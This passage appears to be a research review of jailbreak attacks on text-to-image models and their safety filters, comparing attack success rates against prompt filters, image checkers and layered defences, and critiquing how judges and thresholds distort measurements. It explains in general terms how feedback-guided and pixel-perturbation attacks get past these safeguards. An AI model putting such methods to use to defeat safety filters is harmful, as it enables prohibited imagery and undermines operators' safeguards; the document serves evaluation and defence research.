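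Some studies also report how often a successful prompt works again, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary success rate. *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a headline success rate of up to 99.63%, but this is the share of already successful prompts that succeeded a second time. Its best rate for new prompts was almost as high, at 99.30%. The two rates differ far more for other attacks. Against one text filter, Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 5.3% of new attempts, while 88.1% of its successful prompts worked again. The second figure measures how reliably those prompts could be reused, not how easily the attack found them.

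### Seven attacks on GuardT2I

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the most informative outside test of a single prompt filter in *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models*. They ran seven attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 protected by GuardT2I, starting from 400 I2P prompts divided equally among sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content. They evaluated the images mainly with NudeNet for sexual content and Q16 for the other three categories, and used a vision-language model as a second check. The table gives averages over the four categories.

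| Attack | Guided by feedback | Bypass rate | Success (NudeNet or Q16) | Success (vision-language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Yes | 18% | 13% | 15% |
| SGT | No | 18% | 16% | 16% |
| Ring-A-Bell | No | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| DACA | No | 79% | 57% | 65% |
| MMA-Diffusion | No | 68% | 62% | 64% |
| PGJ | No | 78% | 65% | 66% |
| MJA | Yes | 91% | 82% | 82% |

The success rate against GuardT2I depends on the attack, so it makes little sense to quote a single figure for the filter's robustness. By the lower-bound argument, its vulnerability under these conditions is at least 82%. A tester who ran only SneakyPrompt would have measured 13%, close to the 11.68% average that Yang and colleagues reported when they introduced the filter, and might have concluded that the original result had held up.

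Of all the attacks, SneakyPrompt had the lowest success rate and MJA had the highest. These were the only two that used feedback, so access to the filter's responses didn't determine the outcome. Four attacks that never contacted the system did much better than SneakyPrompt. MJA, which Zhang and colleagues designed themselves, needed about 6 queries per success against GuardT2I, compared with about 20 for SneakyPrompt. These counts exclude queries on targets where the attack failed.

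An attack that works well against one filter may work badly against another. Against a text classifier in the same study, SneakyPrompt succeeded 53% of the time and PGJ 5%. Against GuardT2I, SneakyPrompt succeeded 13% of the time and PGJ 65%. Testers therefore can't assume that the strongest attack on one filter will be the strongest on the next.

Some of the results are hard to reconcile with those reported by GuardT2I's designers, Yang and colleagues. They measured attack success rates of 3.16% on the released Ring-A-Bell prompts and 10.2% on the MMA-Diffusion prompts, compared with 49% and 62% here. Their figures were probably not mistaken, because Qi and colleagues got similar results to theirs on two other prompt sets. When Qi and colleagues tested GuardT2I for comparison with SafeGuider, it missed 25.5% of the sexual I2P prompts and 11.0% of the P4D prompts, close to the 26.4% and 8.75%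 that its designers had reported.

Part of the gap may come from the content tested. GuardT2I's word list consists mainly of sexual terms, and three of the four categories in the seven-attack comparison were not sexual. The judge may also have contributed, since Jin and colleagues found that Q16 wrongly flags about 6% of harmless pictures. Zhang and colleagues' results table omits the original I2P prompts, so a reader cannot tell how many would have succeeded without an attack. The 82% is good evidence that someone who sees only the system's responses can usually beat this filter across these categories. It is weaker evidence about sexual content alone, which was harder than average for all the attacks.

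### Latent Guard and SafeGuider

Zhang and colleagues ran the same seven attacks on LatentGuard. Success rates ranged from 72% to 91%, and at least 83% of each attack's prompts passed the filter. The narrow range suggests that LatentGuard blocked little. It also missed most harmful prompts in tests by Kim and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. When a filter misses most unaltered harmful prompts, an attack adds little, and a high attack success rate mostly measures how often the generator produces the content.

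There appears to be no published test in which an outsider tuned an attack to SafeGuider. The only outside figures come from Huang and colleagues and from Jing and colleagues, who compared it with their own defences on prompts not adapted to it. Nobody outside the design team has therefore checked the 1.84% from SafeGuider's adaptive test. GuardT2I gives reason for caution, because its designers' figures also looked good until somebody else tested it against a wider range of attacks.

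### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Operators often combine several defences, such as a prompt filter, concept erasure and an image checker. If a prompt filter and an image checker each miss 10% of prohibited requests, together they miss 1% (10% of 10%) only if their errors are independent, meaning that the checker is no more likely to miss a request that got past the filter than any other.

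Suppose that a system receives 1,000 requests for prohibited pictures, and that the prompt filter and the image checker, each tested alone, miss 100 of them. With these miss rates, the number of requests that get past both depends on how much their errors overlap. If the errors are independent, 10 requests get through. If both layers miss exactly the same requests, all 100 get through and the second layer adds nothing. If their errors never overlap, none gets through.

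For miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share that gets past both is

m₁m₂ + ρ × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between the two defences' errors. With both rates at 10%, a correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the figure for independent errors.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides measurements for checking the assumption on real filters. It tested a word list, a text classifier and two image checkers on Stable Diffusion 1.4, separately and together, using 6,432 prompts in 14 categories. With no filter, an average of 79.0% of prompts produced a prohibited picture. The word list alone reduced this to 11.9%, the text classifier to 24.7%, and the image checkers to 66.2% and 51.0%. (The paper's table gives 17.0% for the text classifier, but its 14 category results average 24.7%.) With all four filters together, the rate was 8.9%, more than four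 times the roughly 2.0% expected if their errors had been independent.

Some of the excess arises because certain categories are hard for several filters at once, but errors also overlap within a category. For pictures of political figures, the word list alone let through 17.8%. If the errors were independent, adding the text classifier should have reduced this to about 6%, given the classifier's own miss rate in that category. With the classifier and both image checkers added, the rate was still 17.7%. The team had taken names in the word list from the test prompts, so the 17.8% is probably lower than it would be on new prompts.

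Defences can also miss the same prohibited content when each checks only part of it. *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (2025) studied pictures that contain written words, where the words and the scene are each harmless but together convey something prohibited. All the generators tested produced such pictures, at rates from about 10% to 70%. Filters that checked only text or only images failed to stop them. Adding another filter of either kind would not help much, since neither checks the words and the scene in combination.

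Even if the layers' errors were independent on ordinary requests, the layers could still fail together under attack, because an attacker looks for requests that all of them miss. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, the four filters together stopped every explicit pornographic prompt in the full collection when there was no attack. Under MJA, the strongest of five attacks, 48% of attempts in that category succeeded. Averaged over all categories, MJA's success rate against the four filters was 25%, and the other attacks' rates were between 3% and 9%.

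### Whether the attack was aimed at every layer

Reports on layered systems seem to conflict. AEIOU combined with concept erasure stopped both of its designers' attacks on every target. The largest outside study, *Transstratal Adversarial Attack* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested 14 generators and 17 safety modules, including prompt filters, concept erasers and image filters. Its attack succeeded 85.6% of the time on average.

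The two results are compatible because the attacks had different aims. Neither attack on AEIOU was designed to defeat the erasure as well as the filter, whereas Xie and colleagues designed their attack to defeat all the layers together. They report that it beat earlier methods by 73.5%. If this means percentage points, the earlier attacks succeeded only about 12% of the time, which would fit their description of those attacks as largely ineffective against layered systems. Someone testing the same systems with only the earlier attacks would have found the layers highly effective.

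Wen and colleagues found a similar gap on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They kept the generator's own image checker on and added a filter that examines the prompt and the picture together. Six earlier attacks succeeded on between 12% and 47% of new attempts with I2P prompts, while their own attack, designed for layered systems, succeeded on 83%. In both studies the best attack was the researchers' own, and they may have put less effort into getting good results from the others. That could explain part of the gap, but it doesn't change the best attack's success rate.

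The 85.6% rate is an average over 14 generators, so it could also combine systems that almost always failed with others that rarely did. It does not mean that an attack passed 17 modules at once. The result shows that layering does not reliably protect a system, though some particular combination may still be strong.

Jin and colleagues ran five published attacks on a prompt filter and an image checker. All five had low success rates, but the filters were only partly responsible. For SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, each attack's bypass rate equaled its success rate on every generator, so the two filters were the only obstacle. DACA and PGJ often got past both filters but mostly produced acceptable pictures. An attack that kept more of the prohibited content could have succeeded much more often against the same filters.

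*GuardPaint* (2026) builds on that benchmark by adding a defence that checks and repaints parts of the picture during generation. It reports that DACA's success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 8.25% to 1.94%, while SneakyPrompt's rate on FLUX.1 fell only from 8.25% to 6.99%. The starting figures come from the benchmark, which used 400 prompts. The 1.94% must come from a different number of prompts, because 7 successes out of 400 would be 1.75% and 8 would be 2%, so the rates before and after aren't directly comparable. The attacks are also general ones that predate the defence.

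Concept erasure needs the same scrutiny when it is one of the layers. *MacPrompt* (2026) reports success rates of up to 92% for sexual content and 90% for violence, and says its attack breaks advanced erasure methods.

### What layers still add

A layered system is at least as hard to beat as its strongest layer, since a prompt has to pass all of them. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, MMA-Diffusion succeeded 64% of the time against the word list and 23% against the text classifier, but only 5% against all four filters together. MJA succeeded 41% of the time against the word list, the single filter that blocked it most often, and 25% against all four.

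Layering helps most when the layers make different errors. One of the two image checkers in that study was good at catching pornography and poor at catching blood, and the other had the opposite strengths. For pictures of theft and robbery, the best single filter let through 5.3%, while the combination let through 0.8%. An image checker also has an advantage over a second prompt filter, because it can catch a plainly prohibited picture however cleverly the prompt is worded.

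Layers also make the search harder. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* that an attacker facing a full chain of defences has to meet several linked conditions with sparse feedback and a limited number of queries. A bare refusal doesn't show which layer caused it. Wen and colleagues argue that a change that gets a prompt past one layer can make another layer more likely to catch it. Their evidence for this is thin. One type of change succeeded 65% of the time against an image classifier and 53% against the joint text-and-image filter, which may only mean that the second filter was harder to beat.

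The extra attempts matter most if the operator limits them. If an attacker tries 20 unrelated prompts before the operator closes the account, and each has a 10% chance of passing a single filter, the chance that at least one gets through is 88%. A second filter with independent errors cuts each prompt's chance to 1% and the overall chance to 18%. With the correlation of 0.3 from the earlier example, the overall chance is 53%. The second filter therefore still helps when the errors overlap, but much less than it would if they were independent.

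An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than these figures. Wen and colleagues needed about six queries per prompt, and MJA needed about eight per success against a text classifier and an image checker together. An account limit of 20 refusals would not stop either attack on a single target, although it might stop someone who wanted many different pictures.

Each added filter also brings its own false alarms. If two filters each block 5% of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, together they block 9.75%. An operator would prefer the filters to wrongly block the same harmless requests but miss different attacks. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* reports low miss rates for its four-filter combination but no false-positive rate, so its results do not show whether ordinary users could tolerate the system.

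## Tests of image checkers in systems that accept pictures as input

Many image generators now accept pictures as well as text, so a user can ask for an edit or a new scene based on an existing picture. An attacker can therefore alter the uploaded picture instead of the wording. In a 2026 test of one such attack against three image checkers, the checkers blocked most attempts when the attacker ignored them. When the attacker could resubmit pictures and see which ones got through, the checkers blocked at most a tenth of attempts in tests that used text descriptions as targets.

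### Why pictures are easier to tune than words

Unlike words, pixel values can change in small steps. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 brightness values, and an attacker can adjust all of them slightly at once. The generator's encoding of the picture changes smoothly with these values, so the attacker can use gradients to search for effective adjustments.

Let x be the original picture and δ the attacker's change to it. In the notation used earlier for prompts, the attacker's problem is to

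maximise M(G(x + δ), t), subject to F(G(x + δ)) < τ and |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every brightness value i

The limit on δ keeps the change too small to notice, so the upload still looks harmless. This matters if the operator screens uploads, as OpenAI does. If nobody screens them, the attacker has no reason to keep the change small, and a test that imposes the limit may understate the danger.

The checker receives only the generated picture, G(x + δ), so it can't detect changes to the upload. But the attacker can't edit the generated picture directly, and the generator may lose fine detail meant to mislead the checker, as the experiment with Espresso suggested.

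In *Mirage*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their own picture-based attack with the word search from *SneakyPrompt*. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the picture attack succeeded against 80% to 84% of text targets, depending on the checker, and needed two to four queries per success. The word search succeeded against 26% to 51% and needed 36 to 40 queries. The tenfold difference in queries is hard to explain only by the possibility that the researchers may have tuned their own attack more carefully.

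### Checkers without an adaptive attacker

Some checkers miss prohibited pictures that nobody has tried to disguise. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando and colleagues exactly identified 15 of the 17 concepts stored in Stable Diffusion's checker and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 were sexual, so the checker did not block violence or gore. It also wrongly blocked 8 of 15 pictures from a harmless request for Donald Trump in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers substituted other people. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* found that the checker let some sexual pictures through as well.

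Other small checkers have different gaps. According to Qu and colleagues, Q16 covers nine of the 11 categories in UnsafeBench but not sexual content, while NudeNet covers only sexual content. Researchers often combine them, and together they had an F1 score of 0.67 on the categories they cover. The general vision-language model GPT-4V scored 0.71 across all 11. Stable Diffusion's checker scored 0.83 on real-world sexual pictures and 0.73 on generated ones.

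Ordinary image edits can also change a checker's decision. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested the image-moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google with seven simple edits, such as blurring and changes of colour, that used no knowledge of the services. Each service flagged more than 90% of 1,000 pornographic pictures before they were edited. The team counted only the pictures that a service had flagged, which separates its robustness from its ordinary accuracy.

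The most effective edit of fixed strength got 44% of the flagged pictures past Amazon's service, 8% past OpenAI's and 6% past Google's. The team limited how far edits of adjustable strength could change a picture. Under a moderate limit, one such edit got 46% of the pictures past Amazon's service, 32% past Google's and 30% past OpenAI's. These rates are for single edits, not for the best edit on each picture. OpenAI's service was less stable on UnsafeBench pictures, where a fixed edit reversed up to 35% of its decisions to block, and self-harm was the weakest of the three categories tested.

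### Attacks on the picture that the checker judges

Optimised changes to a picture can cause far more misclassifications than random changes of the same size. Qu and colleagues tested seven open checkers, each on pictures it had classified correctly, using random noise and three standard white-box attacks. No brightness value could change by more than 1% of its range. They then fine-tuned one of the models, LLaVA, on UnsafeBench and tested it the same way. The table shows how often the checkers still classified generated pictures correctly; the fine-tuned model's figures come from a separate collection.

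| Checker | Random noise | Most damaging attack | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small checkers | 99.9–100% | 0–0.3% | 29–44% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.9% | 32.4% | 63.4% |
| LLaVA | 95.9% | 46.9% | 66.6% |
| LLaVA after fine-tuning | 96.6% | 88.4% | 91.2% |

The most damaging attack defeated the small checkers almost completely, although the averages that Qu and colleagues emphasise make them look moderately robust. The vision-language models InstructBLIP and LLaVA resisted attacks better. The tests included harmless pictures as well as prohibited ones, so some of the errors are false alarms.

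Vision-language models built for moderation can also be vulnerable to adversarial images. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites a test of Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision in which optimised changes to the picture raised the share of harmful content the model misclassified from 21% to 70%.

The attacker's knowledge of a detector greatly affects how many pictures it catches, even when the permitted change to each picture stays the same. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) examined the detector that the organisation LAION used to remove pornography from a public collection of pictures. The detector is a CLIP encoder with a small classifier on top. It caught 99.6% of pornographic pictures when they were unaltered, 28.2% when the attacker had the encoder but not the classifier, and none when the attacker had both.

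These results apply directly to a service that screens uploaded pictures, because the attacker controls every pixel the checker receives. They don't show that the small checkers would fail as badly on a generator's output, which the attacker can influence only indirectly.

### One attack at three levels of regard for the checker

Shi and colleagues tested checkers placed after Stable Diffusion 1.5, using three versions of their attack. The simplest ignored the checker. Another used a general guess about what checkers tend to block, and the full version also used the system's accept-or-refuse responses. The attacker never saw a checker's internals, scores or threshold.

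The three checkers were a classifier built on a vision transformer (ViT, a common type of image network), NudeNet, and Stable Diffusion's own checker, which uses CLIP. Some targets were text descriptions from I2P, and others were prohibited pictures. The table gives the bypass rates.

| Target | Regard for the checker | CLIP checker | ViT classifier | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None | 43% | 20% | 14% |
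| Text | General guess | 63% | 40% | 39% |
| Text | Feedback | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Picture | None | 4.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Picture | General guess | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Picture | Feedback | 80% | 18.5% | 43.5% |

Most comparisons between adaptive and non-adaptive attacks also change the targets, the generator or the whole method of attack. Here those stay the same, so the differences within each column come from how the attacker dealt with the checker. Testing only the simplest version would have made NudeNet look much more effective than it was, because with text targets it blocked 86% of those attempts but only 4% under the full attack. The general guess helped with text targets but hardly at all with picture targets, so it was a poor substitute for access to the checker.

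Shi and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it bypassed the image checker and the generated picture was similar enough to the target by an automatic measure. With feedback and text targets, the success rates were 84%, 80% and 84%. With picture targets, the success rates were within half a percentage point of the bypass rates.

The comparison does not fully separate feedback from repetition. The two simpler versions apparently submitted each altered picture once, while the full version could submit again and again. A generator's output varies by chance, so some pictures would eventually get through even if the attacker learned nothing from refusals. If a single attempt passes with average probability p, then n independent attempts get at least one picture through for at most

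1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

of the targets. The actual share is lower when some targets are harder than others. Shi and colleagues give the query limit as 20 where they define the bypass rate and as 50 where they compare attacks. The table below applies the formula to the general-guess rates for picture targets.

| Checker | Most that 20 repetitions could achieve | Most that 50 could achieve | Measured with feedback |
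|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP checker | 79% | 98% | 80% |
| ViT classifier | 10% | 22% | 18.5% |
| NudeNet | 26% | 53% | 43.5% |

With a limit of 20 queries, repetition could account for nearly all of the CLIP checker's increase but only about half of the bypasses against the other two checkers. With a limit of 50, it could account for all of the results. Successful attacks on the ViT classifier took about nine queries on average, which fits the lower limit better. These calculations are rough because a rate of 0.5% probably represents one picture out of 200. A control that resubmitted pictures without using the responses would show whether repetition explains the results. The case for operators limiting attempts is the same either way.

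The 18.5% bypass rate against the ViT classifier is also only a lower bound on what an attack could achieve. When Shi and colleagues tripled the permitted change to the uploaded picture, the rate went from 20% to 18%. A larger allowance can't weaken the best possible attack, so the small drop, though it may be chance, suggests that the search or the query limit was holding the attack back. An attack designed around a particular checker could do better. *AdvI2I* (2024) reports that a picture-input attack adapted to Stable Diffusion's checker got past it.

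All three generators in the study are older open models, and the checkers are small public ones. The results are therefore weak evidence about current services that use a large vision-language model to check both uploads and outputs and can suspend accounts.

### Why the checkers differ

A checker's bypass rate depends heavily on the generator in front of it. With picture targets and feedback, Shi and colleagues measured these rates:

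| Generator | CLIP checker | ViT classifier | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 80% | 18.5% | 43.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 28% | 98% |
| Kandinsky 2.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On Kandinsky 2.2 the attack usually got through on its first or second query, so feedback can't explain much of the result. By the similarity measure, 64% to 82% of the attacks on Kandinsky succeeded. The checkers may have been poor at recognising that generator's pictures, or the pictures may have been less explicit. Testing the checkers on undisguised prohibited pictures from each generator would help to separate these explanations.

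The checkers also detect different things, so their results can differ widely. In one test in *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), NudeNet flagged 51% of the generated pictures, Q16 flagged 12% and Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 1.5%. An attack that makes a picture less similar to a stored concept may still leave a body part that NudeNet can detect.

The CLIP checker was the easiest to pass in every row of the three-level comparison, possibly because it relies on the same family of encoder that these generators use to read uploaded pictures, so the two may share weaknesses. Thresholds could also matter, since the ViT classifier may do better partly because it blocks more pictures of every kind. Shi and colleagues' measures do not include false-positive rates, which would help show whether it does.

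### Adversarial training

One remedy is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked examples. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models* tests it with a simple detector that gives each picture the label of the most similar reference picture. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the detector caught 99.4% of unaltered pornographic pictures but only 4.2% of altered ones. With an adversarially trained encoder, it caught 98.4% of the unaltered pictures and 82.8% of the altered ones, while the false-positive rate rose from 4.6% to 7.8%.

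The attack was adaptive because the researchers computed it on the retrained encoder. They also allowed changes twice as large as those used in training. In related tests of the same family of encoders, they confirmed that attacks with very large changes always succeeded, that a longer search made little difference and that a black-box attack did no better than the white-box one. Athalye and colleagues recommend checks of this kind.

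But the attacker did not have the reference pictures. The 82.8% might fall if they did, since full knowledge reduced the LAION detector's rate from 28.2% to zero. The researchers also combined the two detectors, blocking a picture if either one flagged it. They attacked each detector separately and counted a picture as missed only if both attacks worked. This count is cautious because a real attacker would have to fool both detectors with a single picture. By this count, the combination caught 91% of altered pictures, but it also wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless unaltered ones.

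Shi and colleagues suggest that adversarial training could also protect the encoder that reads uploaded images in a generator. They did not test this, and they warn that such training often makes a model less accurate.

### Cleaning or re-checking the input

An operator could instead try to remove hidden changes from an upload before the generator processes it. Shi and colleagues also list this remedy but again do not test it. A convincing test would let the attacker look for changes that survive the cleaning. *AdvI2I* did this for a defence that adds random noise, adapting its attack to the noise.

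*SelfGuard* (2026) describes a detector for altered pictures sent to vision-language models. Its AUROC was above 0.96 for every size of change tested, including on types of attack absent from its training data. This test of *SelfGuard* was non-adaptive because the attackers optimised the pictures against the vision-language model and did not try to evade the detector.

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2025) based *SC-Pro* on the observation that many attacks stop working when the input changes slightly. It generates 16 outputs from slightly different inputs, runs an existing checker on each and blocks the request if the checker flags enough of them. They tested it on 61 attack pictures from MMA-Diffusion, which also has a version for picture input. The table shows one variant, which alters the encoding of the uploaded picture.

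| Checker | Attack bypass rate, alone | With SC-Pro | Harmless requests allowed, alone | With SC-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's | 79.2% | 8.2% | 97.8% | 86.9% |
| MultiHeaded | 26.2% | 8.2% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Q16 | 68.9% | 52.5% | 99.5% | 88.5% |

SC-Pro improved MultiHeaded with no measured increase in false positives, but it raised the false-positive rate of Stable Diffusion's checker from about 2% to 13%. Q16 improved least, probably because it does not cover sexual content, and checking a picture 16 times does not change what it covers.

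The figures in the table come from a fixed set of attacks, although Park and colleagues also ran adaptive experiments. An attacker who knows about SC-Pro would look for a change that works across most of the nearby inputs. SC-Pro also has to generate 16 pictures per request. In the tests with text input, this took 65 seconds, and a faster version with a simplified generator took 2.5 seconds.

Two other designs examine the picture while the generator is still forming it. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) reports only a small drop in performance on prompts from three published attacks, and *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 93.8% on a prepared set of adversarial prompts. Both tests used text prompts that nobody had tuned against these detectors, so they give little indication of how the designs would handle an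 altered input picture.

### Stronger vision-language checkers

A large vision-language model can cover more kinds of content than a small checker, but size alone does not make it robust. OpenAI says its moderation service is built on GPT-4o, but Alecci and colleagues changed many of the service's decisions with edits that were not designed around how it works.

The fine-tuned LLaVA did best of the checkers in Qu and colleagues' robustness tests, with 88% of its classifications still correct under the most damaging attack. The test was adaptive because they ran the attacks on the fine-tuned model itself, but they used standard attacks without redesigning them for it.

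The size of the improvement is surprising, because the fine-tuning used about 8,000 labelled pictures and no attacked examples. The model may have learned more reliable features, or it may have become so confident that the gradients were too small to guide the attacks, a false sign of robustness that Athalye and colleagues describe. Repeating the attacks with larger permitted changes to the pictures would help show which explanation is right, since a working attack should then succeed nearly every time.

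## Checks on the measurements themselves

A success rate depends on the attack and the filter, but also on who judges the pictures, how many pictures the tester generates for each prompt and how long the tester keeps trying. In one 2026 study, changing only the judge lowered an attack's success rate from 58% to 2%.

### Getting through and producing something prohibited

An attack with a higher bypass rate than another can still have a lower success rate. Li and colleagues tested six attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 behind ShieldGemma, a prompt filter built on a language model. DACA got 59.33% of its prompts past the filter, but only 13% to 17% of all its prompts produced a prohibited picture, depending on the judge. Li and colleagues' own attack got fewer prompts past the filter, 49.33%, but about 32% of all its prompts produced a prohibited picture. Among prompts that passed the filter,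 roughly a quarter of DACA's and two thirds of those from Li and colleagues' attack produced one.

An operator who wants to know how many prohibited pictures reach users needs the success rate. Neither the success rate nor the bypass rate shows how well the filter recognises dangerous prompts. The bypass rate includes harmless rewrites that the filter was right to let through, and the success rate leaves out the filter's mistakes when the generator draws something acceptable. Running the same prompts with the filter switched off helps to separate the filter's effect from the generator's. Suppose that 40 of 100 prompts produce prohibited pictures without the filter. With the filter on, 30 prompts pass, including 10 of those 40. The bypass rate is 30% and the success rate 10%, but the filter missed 25% of the prompts that produce prohibited pictures without it.

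Both rates are misleading if some test requests were acceptable to begin with. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a language-model study that reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities. Of the ten requests in that category, they considered one a clear violation of the relevant policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Jin and colleagues found the same problem in image prompts when they relabelled I2P.

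### How much the judge matters

On OpenAI's GPT-image-2, Li and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 26.67% when MultiHeaded judged the images and 40.00% when Q16 did. These rates would be consistent with 12 and 18 successes on 45 prompts. The choice of judge also changed how the attacks ranked, with an attack called PGJ placing second of six under MultiHeaded and fifth under Q16.

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, found a much wider spread. Their attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large succeeded 57.83% of the time according to the vision-language model Gemma 3, 45.41% according to LLaVA-Guard and 1.70% according to Google's SafeSearch. The results differ partly because the test had 11 categories of harm, while SafeSearch mainly detects adult and violent content. Successful attacks in categories that a judge does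 not cover are counted as failures.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. If r is the true success rate, h the share of prohibited outputs that the judge recognises and f the share of acceptable ones that it wrongly flags, then on average

measured rate = h × r + f × (1 − r)

In their example, attacks on each of two systems succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge correctly flags 76% of prohibited outputs and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable ones from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. The second system then looks less safe only because the judge's error rates differ between the two systems.

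Judges used in practice can have larger errors. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Q16 caught 41.0% of prohibited pictures and flagged about 6% of harmless ones. With those rates, the measured success rate would be about 6% for a generator that never drew anything prohibited and 41% for one that always did. A defence that cut the true rate from 2% to zero would lower the measured rate by less than one percentage point. A tester who knows h and f can solve the formula for r, but only if both were measured on the same kind of pictures as those in the test.

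### What survives a change of judge

Some researchers have checked their results by scoring them with another classifier. In *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from GuardT2I's designers, attacked several defences with 95 sexual prompts. They scored the results first with NudeNet and then with a detector not used in the attack. The table gives the attack success rates for four filters.

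| Filter | NudeNet | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 93.68% | 84.21% |
| Text classifier | 80.00% | 86.32% |
| Image classifier | 100% | 84.21% |
| CLIP-based image checker | 98.95% | 84.21% |

The attack beats all four filters most of the time by either detector's count, but the filters' ranking depends on the detector. The text classifier was clearly the strongest filter by NudeNet's count, while by the other detector's count it was the weakest by only two prompts.

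*TIDIER* (Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) contains the most careful re-scoring. It introduces a defence against hateful pictures that rewrites prompts and corrects the picture during generation. The researchers generated one set of pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and had four judges score it. The scores below measure toxicity, so lower is better. SAFREE is an earlier defence that, like Safe Latent Diffusion, steers the generator.

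| Judge | No defence | SAFREE | Safe Latent Diffusion | TIDIER, prompts only | TIDIER, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Guard (main judge) | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Q16 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The highest score for the undefended generator is twice the lowest, even though the judges scored the same pictures. The relative improvement varies much less between judges. The complete version of TIDIER cut the score by 64% according to the main judge and by 59% according to each of the others. The ranking also stayed the same, except that SAFREE and Safe Latent Diffusion changed places under two judges and tied under Q16.

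Large differences and relative reductions therefore seem more trustworthy than absolute levels or small gaps. This is only a rule of thumb, because TIDIER's test compared just five conditions, some of them far apart, and the ranking of the attacks on GPT-image-2 changed when the judge changed.

### Judges that share parts with the filter or the attack

If the same classifier, with the same threshold, serves as both the image checker and the judge, the measured success rate will always be zero, because the judge will accept every picture that passes the checker. The problem is milder when the two are different classifiers built on the same encoder or trained on the same labelled pictures. They will tend to miss the same unsafe pictures, so the judge is least likely to flag the ones that get past the checker.

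Using the same classifier to guide the attack and judge its results has the opposite effect. The attack will select some pictures that the classifier flags by mistake, and these will count as successes. In Yang and colleagues' study, a NudeNet-type classifier guided the search and NudeNet scored the results. This may be why three of the four rates fell by 9 to 16 percentage points under the second detector, though it can't explain why the fourth rose.

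Ma and colleagues also used Gemma 3 both to guide their attack and to judge it, and the attack's success rate was highest under that judge. This circularity seems to have added little to the rate. A rival attack that used its own models instead of Gemma 3 scored 45.08% under Gemma 3 and 34.42% under LLaVA-Guard, almost the same ratio as for Ma and colleagues' attack. Gemma 3 probably just flags more pictures than LLaVA-Guard does.

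Defence papers can have this problem too. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues used independent judges for their main results, but in one experiment they measured the harm left in repaired pictures with the same score that TIDIER uses to decide whether to repair a picture. That score fell by 72%, from 0.86 to 0.24. On the same generator, Stable Diffusion XL, the main independent judge recorded a fall of 32%. The test with the independent judge included harmless prompts, so circularity may not explain the whole gap.

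Human raters can check whether a classifier's detections are real, but they also disagree with each other. Ma and colleagues had three trained annotators assess 220 pairs of prompt and picture for each attack and generator. A pair counted as a success if the prompt looked harmless and the picture did not. For their own attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the success rate was 3.0% if all three annotators had to agree, 12.0% by majority and 36.5% if one annotator was enough. The automatic judges needed to flag only one of three pictures per prompt, so their success rates should be higher, but a 12% chance per picture could give at most 32% over three pictures, far below the 57.83% measured with Gemma 3.

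Human raters are especially useful for estimating a classifier's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the classifier's performance separately for each system and each attack, since its errors may differ between them. This requires people to label a random sample of pictures from every combination of system and attack. The sample must include pictures that the classifier did not flag, because checking only flagged pictures would reveal false alarms but not the successful attacks that the classifier missed.

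### Thresholds and likeness to the target

Changing a judge's threshold can matter as much as replacing the judge. When Yang and colleagues raised their detector's threshold to 0.4, the attack success rate fell by 8 to 19 percentage points on five systems where it had been above 90%. For violent content, they required a Q16 score above 0.9 because the common threshold of 0.5 had produced too many false positives.

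Some studies also require the picture to resemble what the attacker asked for. Adding a minimum similarity requirement lowered Yang and colleagues' success rates by 2 to 14 percentage points. A strict requirement makes sense for testing whether attackers can get a particular picture, but an operator who wants to block all prohibited pictures should also count those that don't resemble the request.

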